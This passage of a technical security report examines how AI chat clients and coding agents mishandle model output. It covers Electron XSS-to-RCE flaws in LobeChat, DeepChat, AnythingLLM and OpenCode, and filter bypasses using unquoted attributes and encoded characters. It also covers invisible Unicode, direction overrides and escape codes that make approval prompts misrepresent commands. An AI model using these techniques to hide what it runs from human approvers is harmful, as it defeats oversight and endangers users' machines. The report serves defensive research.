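A separate bug removed variables written as `${VAR_NAME}` when people used the insert button, but not when they copied and pasted the code, according to GitLab's *[VS Code] Variables missing when code blocks inserted from Duo Chat suggestions*. For example, `ls ${DOCS}` would become `ls`, which lists the current directory instead of the intended one. The title of a later code change, GitLab's *fix*, refers to "code snippet variable replacements", which suggests that the editor had treated the code as one of its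 own templates, where such variables stand for text to fill in.

In the variable bug, the code on screen was correct and the person did nothing wrong. They could have found the problem only by comparing the inserted code with the chat, which an insert button is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Download buttons: Gemini

The Gemini bug from the previous section, in which nested fences split a code block, also affected a download button. In October 2026, a user reported in *[Gemini UI Bug] Nested Markdown code blocks break outer code fences early* that the button had saved a long document only up to the last line of a diagram, which had its own fenced block. Nothing indicated that the file was incomplete, so the user deleted the chat and lost the rest.

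Before the user deleted the chat, it contained sections that were missing from the file. These sections had fallen outside the code block, where they would have appeared as ordinary formatted text. Markdown could have altered any commands in them in the ways described above, so copying the sections by hand might not have restored them exactly.

The user reproduced the split with markdown-it, which shows that the fences could cause it but not that Gemini's own renderer worked the same way. The user then tried again in three new sessions, and all the downloads were complete. None of those sessions was as long as the original conversation, so the fault may still occur in long ones. The original reporter had found that asking Gemini for an outer fence of four backticks worked, but this only helps people who already know about the problem.

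Other assistants have also had trouble with nested blocks. GitLab's *DuoChat not escaping markdown correctly when being asked to return it* describes README files that users could not copy correctly. *BUG*, a post on OpenAI's forum, reported the display problem in ChatGPT, and a later comment indicates that ChatGPT now handles it.

### When a page changes the clipboard

A web page can also deliberately change the text a person copies. When someone presses the copy keys, the browser notifies the page before copying the selected text, and the page can cancel the copy and supply its own text. An example in *Clipboard API and events* (2023), from the web standards body W3C (World Wide Web Consortium), puts "Hello, world!" on the clipboard whatever the person selected.

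This ability has ordinary uses, such as letting a web spreadsheet copy a range of cells in a form that other programs can use. Copy buttons depend on a similar ability, because the person clicking has usually selected nothing and the page must choose the text.

The clipboard can also hold several versions of the same content, such as plain text and HTML, and the program that receives the paste chooses between them. The versions don't have to match. A person who checks a command by pasting it into a word processor may see the HTML version, while the terminal receives the plain text. Checking in a plain-text editor is more reliable.

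A 2010 W3C draft noted that scripts could "annoy and confuse users" by altering copied data, and made no attempt to prevent it. In *Active malicious PasteJacking exploits in-the-wild affecting user security* (2021), a former editor of the specification defended this position. The editor argued that pages could already control what people copied by changing the selection just before the copy, so removing scripts' ability to alter copied data would inconvenience honest sites and barely hinder malicious ones. The editor thought warnings were probably an excellent idea but wanted browsers to design them. The editor also expected people to start ignoring warnings if many honest sites triggered them.

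The argument about malicious sites is convincing, but it shows only that banning the feature would not help much. People who paste commands would still be unprotected, and the former editor admitted that it is hard to protect those who can use a command line but don't understand the risk. For users of a chat program, the danger comes mainly from other pages, such as one that the model recommends for installation instructions. The chat page itself would be dangerous only if it were malicious or had a flaw that let someone else's code run in it.

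### Line breaks and bracketed paste

Traditionally, a terminal passes pasted text to the shell as if the person had typed it, so a line break acts like the Enter key. If someone pastes `echo hello` followed by a line break, the command runs before they can read it. If they paste two lines, the first runs at once, and the second waits for Enter unless a line break follows it too.

Bracketed paste keeps bash from running pasted text until the person presses Enter. The terminal puts a marker before and after the pasted text so that the shell can distinguish it from typing. GNU's *Readline Init File Syntax*, in the bash manual, explains that the text then enters the command line as a single string, which bash highlights. Bash has supported the feature since version 4.4 and has turned it on by default since version 5.1, as its maintainer, Chet Ramey, confirmed in *In which version was enable-bracketed-paste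 introduced?* (2021).

Bash's *CHANGES 5.1* records that this protection stays off by default in terminals that identify themselves as "dumb" or that bash does not recognise. Some people also turn it off because they dislike the highlighting. Tom H (2021), in *bash bracketed ("reverse video") paste*, explained how to do so and called it a "(mis)feature". Colin Watson replied that having to press Enter was great for avoiding mistakes, and Tom H answered that he would use the feature if it came without the highlighting.

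Bracketed paste gives people time to read a command before it runs, but they still have to notice any errors. They would probably notice a second command they hadn't meant to copy. They are less likely to notice that `__main__.py` has become `main.py`, especially if the chat page also displayed `main.py`. Some characters are invisible even in the highlighted text. Pressing Enter once runs every line of the pasted text, so a long paste needs as much care as a series of separate commands.

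A terminal can also warn the user before it accepts pasted text that contains a line break. This can help where the shell doesn't support bracketed paste, particularly if the warning includes the text. But the warning doesn't appear for a damaged command on a single line, and people who often paste several lines may learn to dismiss it.

### Showing the exact text

A single command is best shown in a code block whose copy button uses the block's parsed contents. The program should keep that string unchanged and add colours, line numbers and HTML codes only to a separate copy for the browser. This would keep the line numbers in Cursor's interface and the HTML codes out of the copied command, but it would not repair a block that had ended too early.

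An insert button could also show the exact text as plain text, without rendering markdown, before adding it to a file. A GitLab user would then have seen `&#39;` in place of an apostrophe, or the gap where a variable should have been. The preview must use the same string that the program will insert. If the editor processes the text again afterwards, as it seems to have done with the variables, the preview will look correct but the file will be wrong.

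People tend not to read long previews closely, and they can easily overlook a missing ending. For downloads, the Gemini user suggested exporting the whole document, or at least warning people when a block seems to end at a nested fence. If the page itself may be malicious, a person can't rely on its preview to show what is on the clipboard and has to check in another program, such as a plain-text editor or a terminal with bracketed paste.

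## Rendered replies that run code

If the interface that displays a reply treats part of it as program code, that code runs when someone opens the conversation. This requires neither a person pasting a command into a shell nor an extractor built to look for one. The person may see a greeting, a diagram or a broken image while a program starts on their computer. No approval prompt appears, because the command bypasses the tool's permission check.

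A rendered reply that runs code is a form of script injection, which falls under OWASP's category of improper output handling. Website developers have dealt with script injection for decades, and *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) argues that the underlying flaw is still the unsafe display of untrusted text. The only difference is that an attacker can try to make the model write the code instead of submitting it to a page directly. In one test, the model received an encoded string and an instruction to return only the decoded result. An input filter could easily miss code in that form, so the protection has to be applied to the model's output.

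Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, examined 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned components related to language models. They found no new kinds of coding weakness. Nineteen of the advisories, about 6%, were tagged as cross-site scripting. This share is only a rough guide to how common the problem is, because the tag doesn't show whether a model wrote the text, and some flaws of this type, including two of those compared below, are tagged only as code injection.

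### From markdown to a running program

Suppose that a model sends this reply:

```text
The greeting is <b>hello</b>.
```

If the markdown renderer permits raw HTML, the browser shows "hello" in bold. This is harmless, but the model's text has added an element to the page, and some elements can run code.

Diagrams provide another way in. Many chat interfaces support Mermaid, a language for describing diagrams in text:

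````text
```mermaid
graph TD
A["hello"] --> B["date"]
```
````

This draws two boxes, labelled "hello" and "date", with an arrow between them. To draw them, the interface passes the block's contents to a separate program, which may accept HTML inside the labels. SVG, an image format written as text, creates a similar risk because it can contain scripts.

The interface then inserts the HTML into the page, often by assigning it to an element's `innerHTML` property, which makes the browser parse the string as part of the page. In React, a widely used library for building interfaces, the equivalent is `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`.

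HTML can hold JavaScript in event-handler attributes such as `onclick`, as well as in `<script>` elements. The browser does not run a `<script>` element inserted through `innerHTML`, but it can still run the code in those attributes. A filter that removes only script elements is therefore not enough.

On an ordinary website, the script can read the conversation or act through the person's account, but it usually can't start programs on their computer. To do that, it needs a more powerful interface, such as a server running on the same machine or a function that a desktop application offers to its own pages.

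### Why Electron applications are exposed

Many desktop chat clients have such an interface because their developers built them with Electron, which packages a browser as an application. Visual Studio Code, Slack and Discord also use it. Developers can write the whole interface as a web page and still give the application access to files and programs. Jin, Chen and colleagues point out in *A Security Study about Electron Applications* that this brings the security problems of web programming to the desktop and opens a new way to attack the local machine.

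*Buzz to Boom* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Electron divides an application. A main process runs in Node.js, a JavaScript environment that can read files and start programs, and other processes display the pages. Electron calls these renderer processes, but "page processes" is clearer here because they are different from markdown renderers. The processes exchange messages through inter-process communication (IPC).

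Under Electron's secure defaults, a script in the page can't use Node.js. A preload script has more access and runs in a separate JavaScript context. It can offer chosen functions to the page, such as one that saves a conversation. When the page calls that function, the main process saves the conversation.

Developers can lose this protection by changing the defaults so that any script in the page can start programs directly. They can also lose it by keeping the defaults but giving the page access to a function that is too powerful. An injected script then has to send a message to the main process, but it may still be able to start programs.

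The desktop chat application Dot had the simplest form of the problem. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2024-57783* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, versions up to 0.9.3 added the model's output to the page through `innerHTML`, in a window with access to Node.js. A CVE number identifies a flaw listed in a public catalogue.

Yu and colleagues studied flaws that form a chain across several processes. Their tool splits the chain at the boundaries between processes, tests each part with many varied inputs and then checks whether the whole chain works. In 589 real Electron applications, it found 23 previously unknown flaws, 22 of which allowed an attacker to run system commands. The attacks began with links that open a desktop application, not with a model's reply, so the figures don't measure how often chat clients are vulnerable. The results still show that isolating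 the page is not enough if the main process trusts the messages it receives.

### OpenCode and CVE-2026-22813

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, had the same problem without using Electron. Starting it in a terminal also started a web server on the user's computer. The server provided a web interface and an API through which other programs could control OpenCode, and some API requests could start any program on the machine.

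According to OpenCode's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-C83V-7274-4VGP* (2026), a page in a public vulnerability database, the markdown renderer for model replies inserted any HTML into the page without sanitising it, which would have removed the parts that can run code. The page also had no content security policy, a set of rules limiting which scripts the browser may run. Browsers let a page send requests to the server that supplied it, so a script in a reply could use OpenCode's API to start a program.

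The official CVE text in the US National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2026-22813* (2026), describes an attacker who controls the model's reply. The advisory describes a different route that needs no model. OpenCode's web interface accepted links that specified which server to load conversations from. An attacker could use a malicious website to persuade someone to open such a link to their own copy of OpenCode, with the attacker's server as the source. The page would then load a fabricated conversation and run the script in it.

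Both descriptions are correct, because prompt injection and the link both lead to the same renderer. Neither avoiding unfamiliar links nor using a perfectly reliable model would have removed the risk on its own. The advisory adds the link because control of the reply alone "would not be enough for a 1-click exploit".

On 9 January 2026, the developers made the web interface ignore the server address in links. They could do this without updating each local copy because the copies loaded the interface's files from a remote server. The change quickly blocked the attack described in the advisory, but it did not make the renderer safe. Anyone who took over the remote server could also have put a script directly into the page.

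Version 1.1.10 disabled the web interface and the API. OpenCode published the advisory on 12 January and credited the user AlbertSPedersen with the report, according to the copy circulated by the French security team CERT-Renater as *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN028* (2026). The advisory mentions no change to the renderer. It recommends the update because older versions would remain exposed to any similar flaw found later.

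OpenCode's server had another flaw that attackers could exploit without injecting a script into a reply. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22812* (2026) explains that the server required no authentication and accepted requests from any website, so a malicious page could run shell commands. Requiring a password would have prevented this, though sanitising replies would not. But a password might not have stopped a script inside OpenCode's own page, which could send requests just as the page does.

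### Why one flaw scored both 9.4 and 6.1

Security databases use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate flaws from 0 to 10. GCVE's *CVE-2026-22813* (2026) lists two scores for the OpenCode flaw: 9.4 (critical) from GitHub under CVSS 4.0, and 6.1 (medium) from NVD under CVSS 3.1. The versions calculate scores differently, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

However, the change of version explains little of the gap. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22813* (2026) gives the same flaw 9.6 under version 3.1. Both GitLab and NVD rate the attack as one that comes over a network, is not complex, needs no account and requires some action by the victim. They differ only on the impact, which GitLab rates as high for confidentiality, integrity and availability, while NVD rates it as low for the first two and none for availability.

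The higher scores fit the flaw better than NVD's values do, because the page can start any program. NVD's values would suit script injection on an ordinary website, where the script can read or change some of what the page holds. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the technical impact as "total".

CVSS scores can be an unreliable guide to what to update first. The three flaws described below in LobeChat, an open-source chat client, could all lead to an attacker running programs on the user's computer, yet their advisories give them CVSS 3.1 scores of 6.1, 9.6 and 6.2.

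### LobeChat, DeepChat and AnythingLLM

The desktop versions of these three chat clients use Electron. Each of the following flaws could cause a program to run when the client displayed a reply.

| Flaw | Entry point | Privileged interface | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| LobeChat, CVE-2025-59417 | SVG image inserted as HTML | A function that opens links without checking them | 1.129.4 |
| LobeChat, CVE-2026-23733 | HTML in a Mermaid diagram | A local address that starts tool programs | None listed; 1.143.2 is the last version known to be affected |
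| LobeChat, CVE-2026-42045 | Content of an unknown type, treated as HTML | A function that runs any command | 2.1.48 |
| DeepChat, CVE-2025-66481 | Mermaid diagram that got past a text filter | Electron's messages to the main process | None at publication; affects 0.5.1 and earlier |
| DeepChat, CVE-2025-67744 | Mermaid diagram with unsafe settings | Electron's messages to the main process | 0.5.3 |
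| AnythingLLM, CVE-2026-32626 | Description of an image in a reply that is still arriving | Node.js, available directly to the page | 1.11.2 |

All three LobeChat flaws involve artifacts, pieces of content, such as images and diagrams, that the model marks with a special tag so that the interface displays them separately. *GHSA-m79r-r765-5f9j* (2025), an entry in OSV's database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes the SVG flaw. LobeChat passed links to the operating system without checking that they led to websites, although a link can also point to a program on the computer. Yu and Liu, who later worked on *Buzz to Boom*, reported the flaw.

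After that fix, LobeChat still passed Mermaid diagrams to the Mermaid library without sanitising them, as OSV's *GHSA-4gpc-rhpj-9443* (2026) explains. The third flaw was that LobeChat displayed an artifact's contents as HTML if it did not recognise the artifact's type, so an attacker could invent a type. According to Corgea's *LobeHub has a Cross-Site Scripting issue that escalates to Remote Code Execution*, an AI agent found this flaw and a person verified it. Showing unrecognised content as plain text would have been safer.

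The demonstrations are strong evidence that a rendered reply can run commands, but weaker evidence that an attacker can make a model write such a reply. For the SVG and Mermaid flaws, the testers asked the model to repeat prepared text. For the fallback flaw, they connected LobeChat to a fake model provider. None of these tests measured how often a hidden instruction in a web page would make a well-trained model write the necessary tag. Attackers have other routes, though. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59417* (2025) also lists compromised servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools.

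AnythingLLM, which lets a model answer questions from a user's documents, had a flaw through which a reply could run code as it streamed onto the screen, but not when someone reopened the conversation. Its markdown renderer, based on markdown-it, had a custom rule for images that put the image's description into the HTML without escaping it. Escaping replaces characters such as `<` with codes that the browser displays as text. NVD's *CVE-2026-32626* notes that AnythingLLM sanitised stored messages with the DOMPurify library but did not sanitise streaming replies.

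Wiz's *CVE-2026-32626* reports that version 1.11.2 added DOMPurify to the streaming display. A month later, OSV's *CVE-2026-41318* (2026) reported that chart captions still lacked it. The unsafe image rule remained, and every other part of the interface that used it sanitised the result. In a shared workspace, a malicious caption could run a script in the browser of anyone who opened the conversation. Version 1.12.1 fixed this.

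The desktop application's Electron settings made such mistakes much more serious. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25378* (2026), `nodeIntegration` was on, which let scripts in the page use Node.js, and `contextIsolation` was off, which removed the separation between the page and the preload script. Both are the reverse of the secure defaults. OSV's *CVE-2024-3166* (2024) identified the same two settings in June 2024, in an earlier vulnerability where the dangerous text came from websites that users added to a workspace. Wiz recommends changing them as additional hardening, which suggests that the 2026 fix did not change them.

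### Why DeepChat's text filters failed

DeepChat's developers fixed the display of Mermaid diagrams several times. OSV's *CVE-2025-58768* (2025), from September, attributes one flaw to an incomplete fix for an earlier one. DeepChat was inserting Mermaid content through `innerHTML`, and version 0.3.5 contained a new fix. By December, DeepChat used text patterns to filter out dangerous attributes, but GCVE's *CVE-2025-66481* (2025) explains that an attacker could bypass the filter by combining two ordinary HTML features.

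One is that quotation marks around an attribute's value are often optional. A browser reads these two lines in the same way:

```html
<p title="hello">A greeting</p>
<p title=hello>A greeting</p>
```

A pattern that expects quotation marks matches the attribute only in the top line. The other feature is HTML's numeric codes for characters, like the one for the apostrophe in the GitLab Duo example. A browser turns `&#101;cho` into `echo`, but a search for `echo` in the original text finds nothing.

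Developers could add patterns for both cases, but they would still have to predict every form that a browser accepts. The simple search for code fences had the same weakness, but the weakness is worse in a security filter because an attacker needs only one form that the developers missed.

DeepChat had a similar failure with SVG images in 2026. Its filter searched for the prefix that marks a link as JavaScript. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-43900* (2026), the check ran before the browser decoded numeric character codes, so an encoded prefix passed and became active once decoded. Version 1.0.4-beta.1 fixed the flaw.

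DeepChat version 0.5.3 patched a flaw that GCVE's *CVE-2025-67744* (2025) attributes to an unsafe Mermaid configuration and an IPC interface that scripts in the page could reach. Stefani, in *DeepChat AI agent XSS-to-RCE via Mermaid and Electron IPC*, warns that fixing one rendering path can leave others open. A better filter could have stopped a particular diagram, but any script that got past it would still have had access to the main process through the IPC interface.

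### Breaking the chain

**Disabling raw HTML** stops the markdown renderer from passing a model's tags into the page. The renderer escapes them instead, so `<b>hello</b>` appears on screen as the model wrote it. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a survey of web security and language models, calls this kind of encoding essential. Most replies lose nothing, since markdown has its own marks for bold text, lists and links.

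But it would not have prevented most of the flaws in the table. AnythingLLM's custom image rule, for example, created unsafe HTML from ordinary markdown. Diagrams and artifacts have their own renderers, which need their own restrictions. Stefani recommends turning off Mermaid's interactive and scriptable features unless an application needs them.

**Sanitising the final HTML** removes anything that could run as code before the HTML is inserted into the page. A good sanitiser parses the HTML instead of searching its text, and keeps only elements and attributes from an approved list. It has to run after every step that can change the HTML. DeepChat's SVG filter ran too early, before the browser's decoding. Mermaid diagrams need a separate check because Mermaid may create their HTML after the markdown renderer has finished.

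AnythingLLM's flaw recurred because each part of the interface had to call the sanitiser separately. A safer design would render and sanitise in one function, so that no other code can obtain the unsanitised output. The custom image rule should still escape its text, because a sanitiser can have flaws.

A strict **content security policy** can stop the browser from running JavaScript in dangerous HTML that enters the page. The policy can allow scripts from the application's own files and refuse any JavaScript written inside the HTML, including in event attributes. It applies to the whole page, so it would also cover places the developers overlooked, such as AnythingLLM's chart captions.

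A policy is useful only if it is strict, and developers sometimes relax one to make a feature work. A policy also doesn't remove the HTML, which could still hide a command or imitate part of the interface. Some features run the model's code on purpose. LobeChat, for example, can display small React programs that the model writes. A policy has to allow those scripts somewhere, so the application needs to isolate them from anything powerful.

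**Isolating the page from system functions** prevents a script running in the page from reaching the rest of the computer. In Electron, this means leaving `nodeIntegration` off and `contextIsolation` on. With these settings, AnythingLLM's page would have had no direct access to Node.js, although an injected script could still have read the conversation.

Isolation depends on what the preload script offers to the page. Stefani advises developers to provide narrow functions for particular tasks instead of exposing Electron's general message interface, as DeepChat did. The main process should also check what it receives. If LobeChat's link-opening function had accepted only web addresses, it would have blocked the route to local programs in CVE-2025-59417.

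**Removing general "run command" interfaces** leaves the page with no function to which an injected script could pass an arbitrary command. OpenCode did this when it disabled its web interface and API. Of the five defences, this one limits the damage from undiscovered entry points the most, but it does not protect the conversation or any passwords and keys that the page can read.

A coding agent has to run commands, but it can do so from the main process, which can receive the model's tool calls and start the commands itself. The page then never has to supply the text of a command. The approval prompt is also safer in a separate window that doesn't render any of the model's output as HTML, because a script injected into the page that displays replies could change the wording of a prompt on that page or press its button.

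## Invisible characters and terminal control codes

An approval prompt that shows a command as plain text, instead of rendering markdown or HTML, avoids most of the problems described so far. But plain text can contain characters that are invisible, change the order in which nearby text is displayed, or control the terminal, so a person who reads everything on the screen may still not know what the command contains.

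### One extra character in `echo hi`

Unicode is the standard that gives each character a number, called a code point. The letter `h`, for example, is U+0068. The zero-width space, U+200B, marks a place where a line may break in languages such as Thai, which don't put spaces between words. It takes up no room and has no visible mark. These two commands differ only by a zero-width space between the last two letters:

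| Command | Display | Code points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | `echo hi` | U+0065 U+0063 U+0068 U+006F U+0020 U+0068 U+0069 |
| With a zero-width space | `echo hi` | U+0065 U+0063 U+0068 U+006F U+0020 U+0068 **U+200B** U+0069 |

In UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text, the ordinary command takes 7 bytes and the one with the zero-width space takes 10. Bash passes the extra character to `echo`, which prints it, so the output looks the same too. If the zero-width space were inside the word `echo`, bash would look for a command with that longer name and print a "command not found" error in which the name looks like `echo`.

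File names are a more serious problem. A folder can contain two scripts that both appear as `safe.sh`, one with a zero-width space in its name. Someone who has read the ordinary script and approves `bash safe.sh` may be running the other one.

Whether a character is invisible also depends on the program that displays it. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. The researchers kept as invisible the 130 that neither showed a symbol nor changed the layout, but warned that some of these might be visible elsewhere. A developer who checks an approval prompt in one terminal therefore can't assume it will look the same in another.

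### Trojan Source and reversed text

When a line mixes English with a right-to-left script such as Arabic or Hebrew, the display program follows Unicode rules to decide the order on screen. Usually the letters themselves determine the order, but Unicode also has invisible characters that change it. The right-to-left override, U+202E, makes the program display the text after it in reverse until U+202C, also invisible, ends the effect. If those two characters surround the `abc` in `echo abc`, a browser displays `echo cba`, but Bash still receives the letters in their stored order.

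Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson, security researchers at Cambridge, showed how direction characters could hide malicious source code. Their announcement, *Trojan Source*, appeared on their group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, on 1 November 2021, after a 99-day embargo that gave software makers time to respond. They put the characters inside comments and quoted strings, where most programming languages allow any text. On screen, part of a comment could then look like working code, or the reverse. They wrote examples in twelve languages that appeared to print nothing but printed a message. These included shell scripts, which they tested in zsh, a shell similar to bash.

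"Trojan Source: Invisible Vulnerabilities" mainly recommends that compilers reject any direction character whose effect doesn't end within the same comment or string, so that it can't rearrange the code outside. It also recommends that editors and code-review sites show these characters as visible symbols. Rust's compiler now reports an error and the C compiler GCC gives a warning, while the Java team considered it a problem for editors to solve. GitHub and Visual Studio Code now make the characters visible.

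Bash has no such check, so the visible symbols matter more for an agent's commands. An approval prompt may also be easier to exploit than a code review, because a reviewer might study the code for some time, whereas a displayed command only has to look plausible for a few seconds. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies Trojan Source to coding agents and warns that someone who approves a `sudo` prompt, which grants administrator rights, may be approving a different command from the one displayed.

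Such attacks seem to have been rare in published code. At Boucher and Anderson's request, GitHub searched more than a billion commits from January to mid-October 2021 for direction characters that had not been ended properly. It found them in 7,444 commits, and 98.8% of the results were false positives. Some came from text in right-to-left languages, and the researchers suspected that most came from faulty developer tools. A warning would therefore usually be a false alarm, but it would appear too rarely to bother many developers. The search is weaker evidence about attacks on agents, because an attacker who uses prompt injection doesn't need to publish the command in a code repository.

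### Codes that control the terminal

A terminal treats some characters as instructions. The carriage return, U+000D, moves the cursor back to the start of the line, so the text that follows overwrites what was there. If a program prints `date`, a carriage return and then `echo`, the user sees only `echo`.

Longer instructions, known as ANSI escape codes, start with the escape character, U+001B. This text prints "hi" in red, with `<ESC>` standing for the escape character:

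```text
<ESC>[31mhi<ESC>[0m
```

The part ending in `31m` turns the text red, and the part ending in `0m` restores the normal colour. Other codes move the cursor to a different line or erase text already on the screen. Programs use these codes for progress bars and menus, but the terminal can't distinguish codes from the program itself from codes in text the program is displaying.

OSV's *GHSA-4hmj-39m8-jwc7* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source agent, that let a tool's title carry escape codes into one of its command-line approval prompts and into the permission log. A malicious title could change what the person saw when deciding whether to approve, and mislead anyone who later read the log in a terminal. The flaw, CVE-2026-35651, has a medium severity score of 5.3 under CVSS 4.0.

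The advisory and VulnCheck's *OpenClaw 2026.2.13 &lt; 2026.3.25* both give 2026.3.25 as the first fixed version. The machine-readable part of OSV's entry gives 2026.3.28, so that version or a later one is the safer choice to install.

OpenClaw's developers now clean each title before it reaches the prompt or the log, which avoids gaps like the one in AnythingLLM's chart captions. They also extended the filter to all codes that begin with the escape character and a square bracket. The old filter presumably recognised only some of these, such as colour codes.

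Terminals accept other kinds of escape code, including some that change the window's title. A filter that replaces the escape character with a visible symbol doesn't need to recognise each kind, because the rest of the code then appears as ordinary text. It should also replace other control characters, since some terminals accept U+009B in place of the escape character and bracket.

The tool description a person sees can also differ from the one the model receives. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) found that nothing in MCP requires the description a person approves to match the bytes sent to the model.

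### Making invisible characters visible in OpenClaw

In March 2026, OpenClaw also changed how its approval prompts display commands. The code change, OpenClaw's *Security*, includes a test with a zero-width space in the name of a script. The prompt now shows:

```text
bash safe\u{200B}.sh
```

The command waiting to run still contains the original character, and the test also checks this. OpenClaw makes the same replacement when it forwards an approval request to a chat service. The person can see that something is unusual and refuse the request.

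OpenClaw's change covers only the characters that Unicode classifies as format characters. These include the zero-width space and the direction characters, but some characters that can be invisible are classified differently. The Unicode standard puts variation selectors, which choose between different forms of a character, in another category, and the escape character isn't a format character either. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information*, an entry in a catalogue of attackers' methods, adds private-use characters, which have no standard meaning and usually appear blank if the font doesn't define them. The pattern in that change would leave all of these unaltered.

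The replacement is also slightly ambiguous, because a command that really contained the eight visible characters `\u{200B}` would look the same in the prompt as one containing a zero-width space. The problem is minor because it makes an ordinary command look suspicious, not the reverse. Giving the inserted codes their own background colour would distinguish the two.

Replacing invisible characters with visible codes doesn't help with look-alike letters. The Cyrillic "х" looks like the Latin "x", and both are visible, so a file name could contain the wrong one without triggering a replacement. *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, a summary of the Trojan Source research, recommends that tools warn about names that mix look-alike letters from different scripts. An approval prompt could show the same warning.

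### Removing, rejecting or escaping

A tool can remove invisible characters, reject any command that contains them, or escape them by showing a visible code in their place. The table compares these methods for the script with a zero-width space and for a Persian file name. Persian spelling often uses the zero-width non-joiner, U+200C, to keep two neighbouring letters from connecting.

| Method | Script with a zero-width space | Persian file name |
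|---|---|---|
| Remove from the display only | Shows `safe.sh` but runs the other script | Shows a misspelt name but opens the right file |
| Remove from the display and the command | Shows and runs `safe.sh` | Doesn't find the file |
| Reject the command | Runs nothing | Runs nothing |
| Escape in the display | Shows the code, then runs the other script if the person approves | Shows the code within the name and opens the right file |

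Removing the invisible character from the display alone creates a new mismatch, because the script's name copied from the prompt no longer leads to the script that is about to run. It leads to the ordinary `safe.sh`, so a careful person who opens the file checks the wrong one and approves the command with more confidence than before.

If the tool removes an invisible character from both the display and the command, the two match, but the tool runs something the model didn't write. The tool must also remove the character before any safety check, because a forbidden word split by an invisible character could otherwise pass the check and be rejoined afterwards. Removal works better for text that doesn't run, such as a tool's title or a folder path. OpenClaw, for example, cleans the folder path before adding it to the model's prompt, according to OSV's *GHSA-2qj5-gwg2-xwc4*.

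Rejecting the command is the safest of these options against an attacker, but banning all invisible characters would block many legitimate commands. Sinhala uses the zero-width joiner, U+200D, in ordinary words, including its name for Sri Lanka. The same character joins several emoji into a single family emoji, and the Scottish flag emoji contains a series of invisible tag characters. A tool with such a ban would refuse to run an `echo` command containing any of these.

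*Unicode Source Code Handling* (Leroy and Davis, 2024), a Unicode standard for programming tools, argues against forbidding direction characters, pointing out that ordinary Hebrew letters can produce a misleading order without any hidden characters. It recommends that editors offer to mark invisible characters but keep their effect on the text. In one example, an Arabic sentence meaning that YouTube is a subsidiary of Google seems to mean the opposite if an editor replaces the direction characters with markers that have no effect on the text.

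However, the stored order determines how a command executes, so it is better to show the codes in that order, as OpenClaw does. This makes long Persian or Arabic messages hard to read, and people who often see such codes may start to ignore them. A prompt could also show the normal text, clearly labelled, below the escaped command.

Another approach is to mark only the invisible characters that have no legitimate purpose where they appear. *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (Freytag, Davis and Scherer, 2026) proposed this for Unicode 18.0, citing spoofing and prompt injection. A program would, for example, display a missing-character symbol for a variation selector that has nothing to modify or for a tag character outside a valid emoji. Valid emoji would look the same.

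This rule is sensible for ordinary text but too lenient for commands. None of the proposal's criteria covers a single zero-width space between two letters, so an `echo hi` containing one would still look normal. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends a stricter rule where text may run as code, disallowing invisible characters unless they are escaped and requiring explicit confirmation.

Bash makes that possible without banning any language or emoji, because the command itself can contain the visible code. In recent versions, this prints the same text as the earlier example with the zero-width space:

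```bash
echo $'h\u200Bi'
```

A tool could reject a command that contains a raw invisible character and ask the model to rewrite it in this form. The person would then approve the same visible characters that bash receives, and bash would produce the invisible character only when it ran the command. Boucher and Anderson suggested the same approach for source code that needs to print direction characters. This form would still make Persian text harder to read, and the tool would depend on the model to rewrite the command correctly, but the person could see any mistake.

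## Approval prompts that show a different command

Even when every character in an approval prompt is visible, the prompt can show the wrong command. A tool usually stores the text shown to the user separately from the argv passed to the operating system, and an error in either can make them differ. OpenClaw, the agent whose prompts now show invisible characters as codes, fixed at least seven such flaws between February and May 2026. Its advisories describe in unusual detail how these errors arise.

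### How a tool builds the prompt

An argv is a list of strings, but people read a command as a line of text, so the tool has to convert one into the other. The simplest method is to put a space between the strings, which can make two different commands look the same:

| argv | Joined with spaces | Joined with quotation marks where needed |
|---|---|---|
| `ls`, `my file` | `ls my file` | `ls "my file"` |
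| `ls`, `my`, `file` | `ls my file` | `ls my file` |

The command in the top row looks for one file, and the one below it looks for two.

Even if a tool carefully converts the argv to text, the text is a separate copy, so the tool can later change one without changing the other. It might trim spaces from the text, shorten it to fit a message, or leave out a part that seems routine. It might also change the argv after creating the text.

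In OpenClaw, the program that shows the prompt and the program that runs the command may be on different machines. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, part of its documentation, describes a central program called the gateway, which sends each request to the apps where a person can approve it. The gateway then forwards the approved command to a node host, which runs it. A request can contain the command twice, as in this one for `echo hi`:

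```json
{
  "command": ["echo", "hi"],
  "rawCommand": "echo hi"
}
```

The node host runs the list in `command`. The string in `rawCommand` is the readable version. The seven flaws, in the order of their fixes, were:

| Flaw | What the prompt showed | What ran | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-26325 | The readable version, or no prompt at all | A different argv | 2026.2.14 |
| GHSA-5v6x-rfc3-7qfr | A harmless Windows command | The command and further arguments | 2026.2.21 |
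| GHSA-6rcp-vxwf-3mfp | The text given to a shell | The text and further arguments | 2026.2.24 |
| GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq | A program's name without its final space | The program whose name ends in a space | 2026.2.25 |
| CVE-2026-29608 | `echo SAFE` | A local file named `sh` | 2026.3.2 |
| CVE-2026-32971 | `jq --version` | `./env sh -c 'jq --version'` | 2026.3.11 |
| CVE-2026-53829 | The start of a long command | The whole command | 2026.5.18 |

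To use any of them, an attacker had to influence the command that OpenClaw received. Prompt injection is an obvious way to try this with an agent.

### Two fields that could disagree

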